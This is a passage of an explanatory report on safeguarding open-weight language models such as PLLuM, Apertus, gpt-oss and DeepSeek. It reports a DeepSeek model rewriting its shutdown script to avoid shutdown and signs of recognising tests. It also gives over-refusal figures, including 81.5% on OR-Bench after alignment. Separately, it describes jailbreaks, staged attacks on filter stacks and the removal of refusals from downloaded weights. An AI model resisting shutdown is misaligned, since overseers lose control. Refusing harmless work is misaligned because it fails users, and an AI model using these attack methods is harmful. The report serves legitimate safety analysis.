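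Filters trained on similar data can still differ in how closely their scores agree. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers that read only text, all trained on the same kind of data. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

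A PLLuM operator could build a similar probe, but it might not work as well. In the August study, the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the prompts that the search generated to evade it. Anthropic's probe was more sophisticated and used every layer of the model, but it was also tested against attackers who had no access to the weights. An attacker can download PLLuM and study the exact model that a town hall uses.

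### What a developer can vary

Yang's evidence suggests that switching to another company's filter, though easy, isn't enough to stop layers from failing together. A developer can make bigger changes to how a layer works and what it reads. For example, one layer could check only the answer while another checks the whole conversation. A rule could also compare a deadline with the official document instead of asking a model whether it looks right. *Deep Ignorance* provides another example by combining data filtering with circuit breaking.

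More varied filters can also cause more false alarms. Suppose two filters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers. Together they flag 5% if they make exactly the same mistakes, but almost 10% if their mistakes are independent.

To measure φ, the developer has to run every filter on the same harmful answers and save each result, even if an earlier filter has flagged the answer. This takes more harmful answers than testing one filter, because joint misses are rarer. Two independent filters that each miss 5% would jointly miss only two or three answers in 1,000.

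The developer should calculate separate results for each language and type of harm, because two filters may look nearly independent overall even if both miss almost all harmful content in Ukrainian.

### Attacks on the whole stack

A φ measured on a fixed set of prompts is a reasonable guide to ordinary use, but an attacker will look for prompts that every layer misses. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that staged attacks designed for layered safeguards can defeat stacks that stop ordinary attacks. Layering still gave partial protection in its tests, because even the best attack succeeded less often than an ordinary attack did on the unprotected model.

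McKenzie and colleagues also expect attacks developed on public models to work less well against a filter trained on private data. Towns and schools that rely on published filters are therefore at a disadvantage, since attackers can practise on the same ones. An operator could train its copy further on private examples. It could then have testers attack the complete service, because even an accurate φ for every pair of filters wouldn't predict how well the whole stack withstands a deliberate attack.

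## Testing the bare model before releasing the weights

The operator of a hosted service can replace a filter that turns out to be weak or take the service offline, but a developer cannot do either for weights that people have already downloaded. Developers therefore have to decide whether to publish the weights based on how the model behaves without external filters and what further training could turn it into.

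Testing the bare model requires two different tests. One measures how often the unmodified model gives harmful answers. The other trains the model to cooperate with harmful requests, then measures how much help it can give.

### PLLuM's red-team results

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For PLLuM's safety evaluation, Kocoń and colleagues used 18,656 harmful prompts, written with ten attack techniques, and 9,724 harmless ones. They tested eight PLLuM models and four Mistral and Meta assistants from the same model families. Of the PLLuM models, only the chat versions had undergone safety alignment.

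| Model family | Attack success, Mistral's or Meta's own assistant | Attack success, PLLuM instruction model | Attack success, PLLuM chat model | False refusals, PLLuM chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B (Meta) | 19.7% | 78.6% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 12B (Mistral) | 21.9% | 77.6% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 8x7B (Mistral) | 31.9% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| 70B (Meta) | 22.3% | 70.7% | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Alignment cut the 12B model's harmful answers from about 14,480 to about 190, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from about 60 to 320. The 8x7B model had a similar reduction in harmful answers but refused more harmless prompts, about 845. None of the models without PLLuM's alignment refused more than 1.2% of harmless prompts.

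PLLuM's instruction models were two to four times as likely to give a harmful answer as the assistants from Mistral and Meta. This is probably because Mistral and Meta had trained their assistants to refuse some requests, and PLLuM's instruction training didn't replace that step. Only the chat versions of PLLuM consistently had attack success rates below 1.5%, although Kocoń and colleagues write that PLLuM models in general did.

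The consortium also published the instruction versions. Someone who wants harmful answers in Polish therefore doesn't need to attack a chat model, because the same page offers a model of the same size that refuses fewer harmful requests. Publishing instruction models has a good purpose, since other developers can align them for their own uses. But a developer who releases a whole family of models has to base the release decision on the least protected one.

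The judges were also models, with Llama Guard classifying answers as safe or unsafe. For false refusals, the team prompted one of its own fine-tuned models and recorded how often it rejected safe inputs. The wording is somewhat unclear, but that model was presumably the judge, since the paper gives a rate for all twelve models.

Errors by Llama Guard matter most when few answers are harmful. If t is the true share of harmful answers, r the judge's recall and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

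m = rt + (1 − t)f

A measured attack success rate of 1% could come from a model that never gave a harmful answer, if the judge had a false-alarm rate (f) of 1%. It could also come from a model with a true rate of 2%, if the judge raised no false alarms but missed half of the harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 made a fair number of mistakes on Polish text in NASK's own tests, so the exact figure of 1% is much less certain than the large gap between the instruction and chat models.

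The chat models may also have had an advantage on this test. Kocoń and colleagues attribute the low rates to extensive adversarial training during alignment. If the prompts in that training resembled the test prompts, the models would do worse against an attacker who used different prompts.

### The same model in English and Polish

A model can look safe because the developer tested it in the wrong language. Kocoń and colleagues tested two assistants on the English original and a Polish translation of DoNotAnswer, a public set of questions that a model should refuse. They then had another Mistral model write new harmful prompts separately in each language, and the Polish ones included typos, slang and dialect.

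| Attack success rate | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DoNotAnswer | 0.74% | 3.51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompts | 0.32% | 24.27% |
| Mistral-Nemo, DoNotAnswer | 1.81% | 2.87% |
| Mistral-Nemo, new prompts | 28.73% | 23.15% |

On the new prompts, Llama gave harmful answers about 76 times as often in Polish as in English. The Polish prompts weren't translations of the English ones, so they could have been harder, but Mistral-Nemo did slightly better in Polish. It seems more likely that Meta's safety training worked well in English and carried over poorly to Polish.

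A developer who tested only on the public benchmark, DoNotAnswer, would have had little warning. Mistral-Nemo's English rate was 1.8% on that benchmark and 28.7% on the new prompts. Kocoń and colleagues suspect that developers' training data may contain well-known benchmarks, and that translation can make a harmful prompt milder or change its meaning. The difference may also arise because the new prompts were better attacks.

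These comparisons covered only the models from Mistral and Meta, so they don't show whether PLLuM's chat models are as safe in English as in Polish. The consortium should test this before a release.

### Removing refusals from downloaded weights

A low attack success rate applies only to the weights as the developer published them. People can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, by training it with rewards for compliance, or by editing the weights directly, while keeping most of its abilities. Russinovich (2026) writes in *Fool's Gold* that altered versions of essentially every popular open model appear within days of its release. Most people who want such a version can therefore download one instead of making it.

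Removing the refusals from a PLLuM chat model would presumably bring its attack success rate back towards the 71–79% of the instruction models. The 1% figure is still useful to a town hall, which has no reason to tamper with its own assistant, but it is little help in judging the risk from someone who wants to remove the refusals.

Most defences try to make refusals harder to remove, and they have had limited success against attackers who adapt. Russinovich, of Microsoft, reviews several of them. One trains the model against a simulated attack, but in the method's own evaluation, 49–68% of harmful requests still got through when the attack varied. Another plants a false signal to mislead the attacker about which part of the model to change. It worked until attackers measured the defended model again, after which they succeeded 65% of the time. Developers can easily overrate a defence if they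 test it with an attack designed for the undefended model, so they should have testers design a new attack for the exact weights they plan to publish.

Filtering the training data lasts longer in some tests, but an attacker who has the missing texts can undo that too.

Russinovich's own method is designed to make the model useless to an attacker even after the attacker removes its refusals. The developer trains the model under a simulated attack so that, once altered, it answers dangerous requests fluently but gets a critical element wrong. A separate part of the training preserves the unaltered model's refusals and ordinary answers.

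A model can learn behaviour that only an attack brings out. Russinovich showed this by training Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write a meaningless marker in response to certain prompts. When training included a simulated attack, the finished model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it wrote the marker in 78.31% of its answers before the attack and 0.14% afterwards.

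Russinovich then tested the method on eight models, using dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After an attack on these seven, between 51% and 90% of answers contained a fatal flaw, depending on the model. The same models without the defence also made such mistakes, but 27 to 84 percentage points less often. Since nothing marks the wrong answers, a person who acted on one could waste a lot of time and money.

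Still, the judge found no fatal flaw in 10–49% of the answers. An attacker who combined 64 answers from Qwen3-14B recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models. When the attacker could check each element, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%. A second capable open model might help an attacker do this checking, so one developer's defence depends partly on what other developers publish.

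The method also fails if an undefended copy of the model is already public. It would do little for the current PLLuM chat models, because anyone can already download their weights and those of the instruction versions. False chemistry instructions could themselves be dangerous, and Russinovich concedes that safe use would require stricter control over the false content than he established. An honest user, such as a toxicologist who removed the refusals because the model wouldn't discuss poisons, might also receive confident errors with no warning.

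None of these defences justifies releasing a model that is safe only if its refusals stay in place. They may discourage casual misuse, but the developer should test the model assuming the defences will fail.

### Testing the model after hostile training

OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

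The resulting models were less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both subjects. Gpt-oss may have raised the biology capability of open-weight models, but at most slightly. On most of the biology tests, existing open models came close to the hostile version of gpt-oss without any such training. The same training would probably have made them stronger too, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage.

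OpenAI's test has a clear advantage over PLLuM's because it measured what a model could do when it didn't refuse harmful requests, while PLLuM's red-team prompts measured whether a model would give a harmful answer. Web access also made OpenAI's test more realistic.

The comparison with o3 is a less convincing reason to publish the weights. OpenAI hosted o3 and could watch for misuse, ban users and change its filters. A slightly weaker model could do more harm if nobody can supervise its use. The result also only estimates the worst case in 2025. OpenAI's researchers had excellent training software and plenty of computing power, but attackers can keep improving their methods as long as copies of the weights exist.

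Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) describes how the American company assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small before publishing their weights. Like OpenAI, the company ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. Its internal evaluations also covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and misuse of the models as agents. One set of evaluations paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

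Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tried to make the model break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.

Thinking Machines Lab reported that both models' results on each internal track were in line with those of other open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. The outside testing and the range of languages make this assessment broader than PLLuM's, and the hostile fine-tuning addresses the problem that refusals can be removed. But the conclusion is relative to other open-weight models, so it could hold even if Inkling were as unsafe as they are.

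### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

Those tests informed individual releases, whereas the Chinese developer DeepSeek has set rules for all its future releases. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 12-page policy summary that DeepSeek put on its website on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so a model approved for the web service may still be refused for download.

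The policy's status is uncertain. The document was gone from the website by 4 December, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on copies saved by users. However, the main provisions are consistent across several news accounts.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026) lists three questions DeepSeek's evaluators must answer before a release: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available in that release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For open weights, they must also repeat the tests with the service's guardrails off.

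The distinction between ability and inclination makes sense for a hosted model. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives DeepSeek's example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. Once the weights are public, someone else can train that tendency into the model. Any finding about inclination is therefore only temporary, and ability should count for much more in the decision to release the weights. The news accounts describe tests with the guardrails off, but none mentions hostile fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI and Thinking Machines carried out.

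DeepSeek sorts each model into a tier by comparing it with other models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
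| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a sufficient, documented safety margin |

With separate tiers, a mediocre average cannot hide one dangerous capability. The red-line analysis draws on a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that the analysis covers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do.

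Outsiders would find it hard to check an L3 decision. The ethics committee has at least seven members. DeepSeek draws them from its own management, safety, legal, product and other staff, and invites outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis. The policy does require evaluators to be independent of the people who manage a model's release. DeepSeek must also explain in each model card, the public document that accompanies a model, which risks it assessed and why it published the model.

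### What DeepSeek's guardrails prevented

A week before the policy appeared, DeepSeek's own model provided an example of how much guardrails can matter. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, on one test, the model rewrote its shutdown script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. News coverage reproduced these figures correctly.

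However, Concordia AI warns that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, particularly on benchmarks like this one. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would resist a real shutdown. The comparison between 40% and 12% is more useful because both come from the same test, though the guardrails could also have changed how often the model recognised the test.

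Concordia AI's tests of misuse are more relevant to someone who downloads the weights. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Someone who runs the model without guardrails therefore loses the most protection against biological risks, where a mistake could be among the most harmful.

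Concordia AI ran these tests through an API, the interface that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. It could turn the guardrails off but didn't retrain the weights, so even its results without guardrails probably understate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed and interpreted the tests itself. The parties agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The unflattering results are some evidence that these terms kept the assessment independent.

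The assessment also exposes a weakness in the tier system. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight model in every dangerous area it tested. If DeepSeek's own tests gave the same result, the model would be rated L1 in every area and wouldn't need a red-line analysis, despite its poor resistance to attacks. Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". The ordinary assessment for L1 models could still stop such a release, but only if DeepSeek sets a demanding standard for the tests run without guardrails.

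### How much risk a release adds

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compared new models with those already public. The idea behind this is marginal risk, the additional harm that a release causes compared with a world in which the developer keeps the weights private. If n people try to cause a certain harm and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of additional successes is

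M = n₁p₁ − n₀p₀

where 1 stands for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it. If an equally good and equally convenient model is already public, both terms are the same and M is zero.

This argument has considerable merit. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 policy paper on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish capable models with open weights. The paper is meant to warn about these systems, but the count also supports the case for publishing a weaker model elsewhere. If a developer withheld such a model, a malicious user would pick one of the Chinese models instead, while a hospital that needed a model on its own computers might lose a good option. DeepSeek's policy adds that defenders can run open models locally and build security tools with them. *Red Lines* treats open release itself as part of the threat, so the two sides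 can accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do.

One difficulty is that ability isn't the only thing that affects M. Suppose 100 people would misuse an existing model and 1% would succeed, which gives one success. A new model is no more capable, but it runs on a laptop and understands Polish, so 200 people try and two succeed. The models would score the same on a benchmark even though the harm had doubled. Thinking Machines recognised this problem and considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

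Small additions can also accumulate. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the best public one, the last model will be about 63% more capable than the one they started from (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each developer can truthfully claim to have added very little. DeepSeek's L1 models can't raise the limit this way, because they must be weaker than the best open model. But another developer's careless release would raise the limit for L1, and DeepSeek could then publish a stronger model with fewer checks.

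The order of the checks makes this worse because, as news accounts describe the policy, red-line analysis starts at L2. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that also crossed it could count as L1 and avoid the analysis. DeepSeek could close this gap by applying the red lines to every model and using the comparison with other models only to decide how much further testing to do.

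The marginal-risk argument does not apply to the first open model with a dangerous new ability. Thinking Machines gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Publishing the weights of a comparable model when no public equivalent exists would give attackers and defenders the same ability at once, and many defenders would need time to repair their systems.

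In such a case, delay has some value even if an equivalent model will be public eventually. Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages, for instance first through a monitored API, then through hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and widening access when the evidence supports it. Waiting leaves the developer free to publish later, an option worth keeping because published weights can't be taken back. If the stages last too long, though, defenders will be practising on an outdated model.

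Marginal risk is therefore a good argument for publishing a model that is clearly less capable than several public ones and no easier to misuse. The argument weakens as the model approaches the capability of the best open models, and it applies only to the harms that the developer has compared across models.

The risk added by releasing PLLuM's weights probably depends on the type of harm. The models' knowledge of weapons is likely to come mostly from the training that Mistral and Meta had already done, so publishing PLLuM added little there. But the consortium trained its models to write much better Polish than the originals, which could help someone produce convincing scams or abuse. The red-team results can't settle this because they compare PLLuM's instruction models with assistants that still had their refusals, which anyone could have removed, and they count a useless harmful answer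 the same as a useful one. A better test would remove the refusals from Mistral's model and ask Polish readers to judge whether its scam letters or PLLuM's were more believable, without knowing which model wrote each one.

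## Keeping the safeguards current after release

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still release better weights, filters and advice, but each operator decides whether to adopt them, and old versions stay in use. On Hugging Face, CYFRAGOVPL lists several dated PLLuM versions side by side. In one copy of that list, the undated 12B base model, apparently the original, had 87 recent downloads, while the August 2025 version had 13.

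### A download that asks for an email address

The Apertus team released version 1.5 on 14 July 2026, according to AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the model's training-data summary. Anyone can download the model from Hugging Face after logging in and clicking "Agree". As Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* explains, users who click accept the Apache 2.0 licence and an acceptable use policy, and share their email address and username with the team.

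Xu and colleagues write that this gate records the user's agreement to the policy and "reaches deployers with updates". If someone finds a serious fault, the team can therefore write to the people who downloaded the model, though it can't make them act.

People who get the model elsewhere don't go through the gate. *Apertus 1.5 8B*, another developer's text-only conversion, has its own gate, which copies the licence step and approves everyone automatically. Its users' contact details presumably go to that developer, who would have to pass on any warning. Others who share copies may not use a gate at all.

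The use policy may not apply to these copies either. In *Apertus*, a thread about version 1.0 on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one member argued that someone who accepts the policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, and that the recipients have to follow only that licence. This seems plausible, since they never agreed to the policy. Meta avoids the problem by making its use policy part of the Llama licence, but this makes the licence less open.

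People can agree to an acceptable use policy and then ignore it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these policies, which apply to users, from model behaviour policies, which developers apply to the model through training or safety classifiers. The Apertus gate adds no technical restriction on what people do with the model after downloading it.

The policy for version 1.0 also describes anyone who runs the model as an "independent controller" of personal data, which in data protection law means someone who decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for doing so lawfully. Operators must cover ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from the operators' use of the model. If a town hall's assistant gives out a resident's home address, the town hall must deal with the complaint, even though it had no say in the training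 data.

### The output filter for deletion requests

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. To help operators with such requests, the Apertus 1.0 team planned to regularly publish a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received. Operators could use the file to remove the data from the model's answers, and the policy strongly advised them to download a new copy every six months.

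Hashing would let the team distribute the list without printing the names of people who had asked it to delete their data. The team hasn't published the details, but an operator's software would presumably hash each name or number in an answer and remove any that matched the list. Any such filter would have some weaknesses. "Anna Kowalska" becomes "Anny Kowalskiej" in some Polish sentences, and the two forms have different hashes. A match would also remove the name of every other Anna Kowalska. And there are only a billion possible nine-digit telephone numbers, so unless the hash was deliberately slow to calculate, someone could try them all and recover the numbers on the list.

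The Apertus team doesn't appear to have released the output filter it promised. In late July 2026, ten months after the release of version 1.0, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* still asked operators to check back for it and stated that "currently no output filter is provided". The page for version 1.5 repeats that statement but no longer promises a filter. The team now plans to update the filters in its training-data pipeline and release new weights at least twice a year, and it strongly advises operators to switch to the new weights every six months. On that schedule, the first new weights after version 1.5 are due by about January 2027.

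### Why deleting a record doesn't change the weights

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) compares language models with search engines. A search engine keeps an index of links to documents, so it can stop showing a page by deleting the entry. A language model spreads what it has learned across its parameters, with no links back to the training texts. If the Apertus team deletes a record from its corpus, the existing weights do not change.

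The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the record. Unlearning methods that alter the finished weights take less compute, but they don't guarantee removal, and Staufer notes that attackers can often recover the information through further training or jailbreaks. An output filter leaves the information in the weights.

A developer also has to find out whether the model learned the fact at all. Staufer's test compares a true statement, such as "Anna Kowalska's profession is nurse", with versions that name other professions. Each version gets a score:

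s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

NLL(h, v) is the negative log-likelihood of the sentence that links person h to value v, and it is lower when the model assigns the sentence a higher probability. In h₀, a general phrase such as "this person" replaces the name, so the first bracket measures how much more likely the name makes the statement. Subtracting the average over people h′ with similar names, weighted by α, corrects for what the model could predict from the name alone. The test counts the fact as learned if the true value gets the highest score.

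Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence, and that larger models had memorised more. A model is therefore less likely to have memorised a fact about most residents of a small town than about a celebrity, but a developer would need to test each request.

A problem with the new Apertus plan is that deleting a record from the new training data doesn't remove what the model already learned from it, though further training might happen to overwrite it. Xu and colleagues made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, so it started with whatever version 1.0 had learned. The team estimates that the main training took about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for version 1.0 and 1.1 gigawatt-hours for version 1.5. Training from scratch twice a year would therefore take roughly 10 gigawatt-hours annually. The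 team hasn't specified how it will produce the twice-yearly weights. Its precautions against memorisation should reduce how much needs deleting.

Regulators disagree about whether model weights count as personal data. Staufer reports that the Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities argued that they don't, because models learn statistical relationships between tokens. The European Data Protection Board says that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. If the weights do count, an operator with a downloaded copy might have to act on deletion requests itself, and it could do little except wait for new weights.

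### What comes with new weights

Replacing a model to delete a few records is a big change for an operator. The weights of Apertus 1.5 70B take up about 132 gigabytes, and switching to them also changes how the model answers. On Xu and colleagues' version of HarmBench, attack success fell from 35.2% to 26.5% for the 8B model and from 31.9% to 29.1% for the 70B model. But the 70B model invented answers to 59.6% of short factual questions, up from 54.0%. The new models also sometimes name another company as their developer, which version 1.0 didn't do.

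Refusals could be a bigger problem for a public service. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, the 8B model refused 3.6% of prompts after instruction training and 81.5% after alignment. Xu and colleagues point out that a model can reasonably refuse some of these prompts, so the increase is more informative than the final rate.

A town hall would have to repeat its tests before switching to a new model, and might decide to keep the old one. It would make sense for the Apertus team to issue the small hash file as well, since an operator could install it the same day and remove at least the exact matches until new weights were ready.

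### A guard model retrained in production

A separate guard model is easier to update because the operator can leave the main model unchanged. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that screens its customers' traffic. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor needed to add protection against 15 new threats, and its largely automatic system handled 14 of them.

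Sangfor's security staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer reports, research papers, online forums and their own attacks. Harmful subjects that the guard has never learned are harder to find, because the requests look ordinary. Customers report some of them. A bank, for example, might notice that the guard lets through requests for help with gambling. Software also searches for conversations that differ from the training data. It represents each conversation x as a vector φ(x) and calculates the average distance to the ten most similar training examples:

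s(x) = (1/10) × Σⱼ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(xⱼ))]

The software scores each conversation by how much it differs from the training data. It keeps those that score higher than 99% of training examples do when each example is compared with the rest. It then groups similar conversations and sends any group of 30 or more to the staff, who decide whether it represents a new kind of harm or only a new topic. This human check also makes it harder for an attacker to poison the training data.

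For each confirmed threat, several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new subject, such as gambling, the harmless examples are also about that subject. They include texts that discourage gambling, so that the guard doesn't learn to block every mention of it. The current guard then labels each example eight times. The software keeps every example that the guard gets wrong at least once or is unsure about, but only some of the others.

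Sangfor trains each new version from the original base model on all the examples kept so far. It releases the version if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise the system adds a round of reinforcement learning or generates new examples, and staff take over after two failures. A typical update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

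Ming and colleagues report results for six of the threats:

| Threat | F1 before any updates | F1 after the update for this threat | F1 after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
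| Harmful requests framed as role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The updates also corrected false alarms. The original guard flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the updated one flagged 1.7%.

The updates did little harm to the guard's existing abilities. Its scores on five of six general safety tests were higher after all the updates than before. On the sixth, a moderation test from OpenAI, F1 fell from 77.0 to 73.8 after the gambling update and then recovered to 76.8. The release rule compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses could still add up over many updates.

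The main tests used Sangfor's own traffic, but the guard also scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on three attacks reproduced from other teams' papers. This is good evidence that it learned the techniques and not just the wording of Sangfor's examples. Its lead over other guard models means less, since their developers hadn't trained them on these particular threats. On the reproduced role-play attack, the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 97.8 against the guard's 97.1.

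The one threat the system couldn't handle was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so a Polish developer could have the same difficulty with Silesian.

The PLLuM consortium could copy Sangfor's retraining more easily than its search for threats. Sangfor can examine the traffic behind its guard, but the consortium can't see what people type into a hospital's private copy of PLLuM. It would depend on operators to report failures, and a hospital may not be able to share the conversations. Operators should also check what each update adds, because a guard trained to block misinformation about territorial sovereignty may apply a definition of misinformation that they don't accept.

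### Adding classifiers to Guard

PLLuM's Guard is more modular. Kocoń and colleagues write that a developer can cover a new risk, such as political persuasion, by training another adapter and turning it on in a configuration file. The language model stays the same and the service keeps running. The existing classifiers' weights don't change either, so adding a new classifier can't make Guard lose its ability to recognise erotic content.

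But each added classifier increases the number of false alarms. Sangfor avoids this buildup by retraining a single guard, but has to retest it against all the old threats after each update.

Adding classifiers also suits requests about new subjects better than requests disguised in new ways. A jailbreak written in mathematical symbols can hide a request about any kind of harm, so the developer would probably have to retrain the existing harmful-content classifier, with the same risk of forgetting that Sangfor faces. Kocoń and colleagues don't report results for any classifier added after release, so the evidence for Sangfor's method is much stronger.

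### Who installs the updates

The consortium doesn't appear to have published Guard. Kocoń and colleagues link to the language models and a demonstration page, but not to the filtering software. CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM 12B-nc-250715* (2025) shows four collections of PLLuM models on Hugging Face, all containing language models. The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs says its space there is for all its models and datasets, but the recent additions it displays are also language models. Guard may be available elsewhere, but a town hall that downloads PLLuM probably won't find it with the weights.

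The town hall could build something similar from Guardrails AI and HerBERT, which are both public, but it would lack the consortium's rules and trained adapters. It could also use a published Polish classifier. Krasnodębska and colleagues released HerBERT-PL-Guard, which is separate from PLLuM's Guard, and SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source community, publishes Bielik Guard. With either classifier, the town hall would still need software to route messages and handle flagged answers, and someone to install new versions.

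*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they are running. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but Ansari rates them ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user isn't highly capable. The ratings are for large commercial services, and Ansari treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

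There seem to be no published figures on how often deployers of open models install the filters that developers recommend. Presumably no one has installed Apertus's deletion filter, because there has been nothing to install. Download counts for public guard models don't measure how widely they are used, since one download could protect thousands of residents or sit unused on a laptop. The counts also don't show whether operators ever updated the models.

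The Apertus team could start by asking the people on its mailing list which version they run and what filters they use. The answers would probably make operators look more careful than they are, since those who ignore updates may also ignore surveys. A ministry that pays for town halls' assistants could get better figures by requiring each town hall to report its model version, filter version and date of last update.
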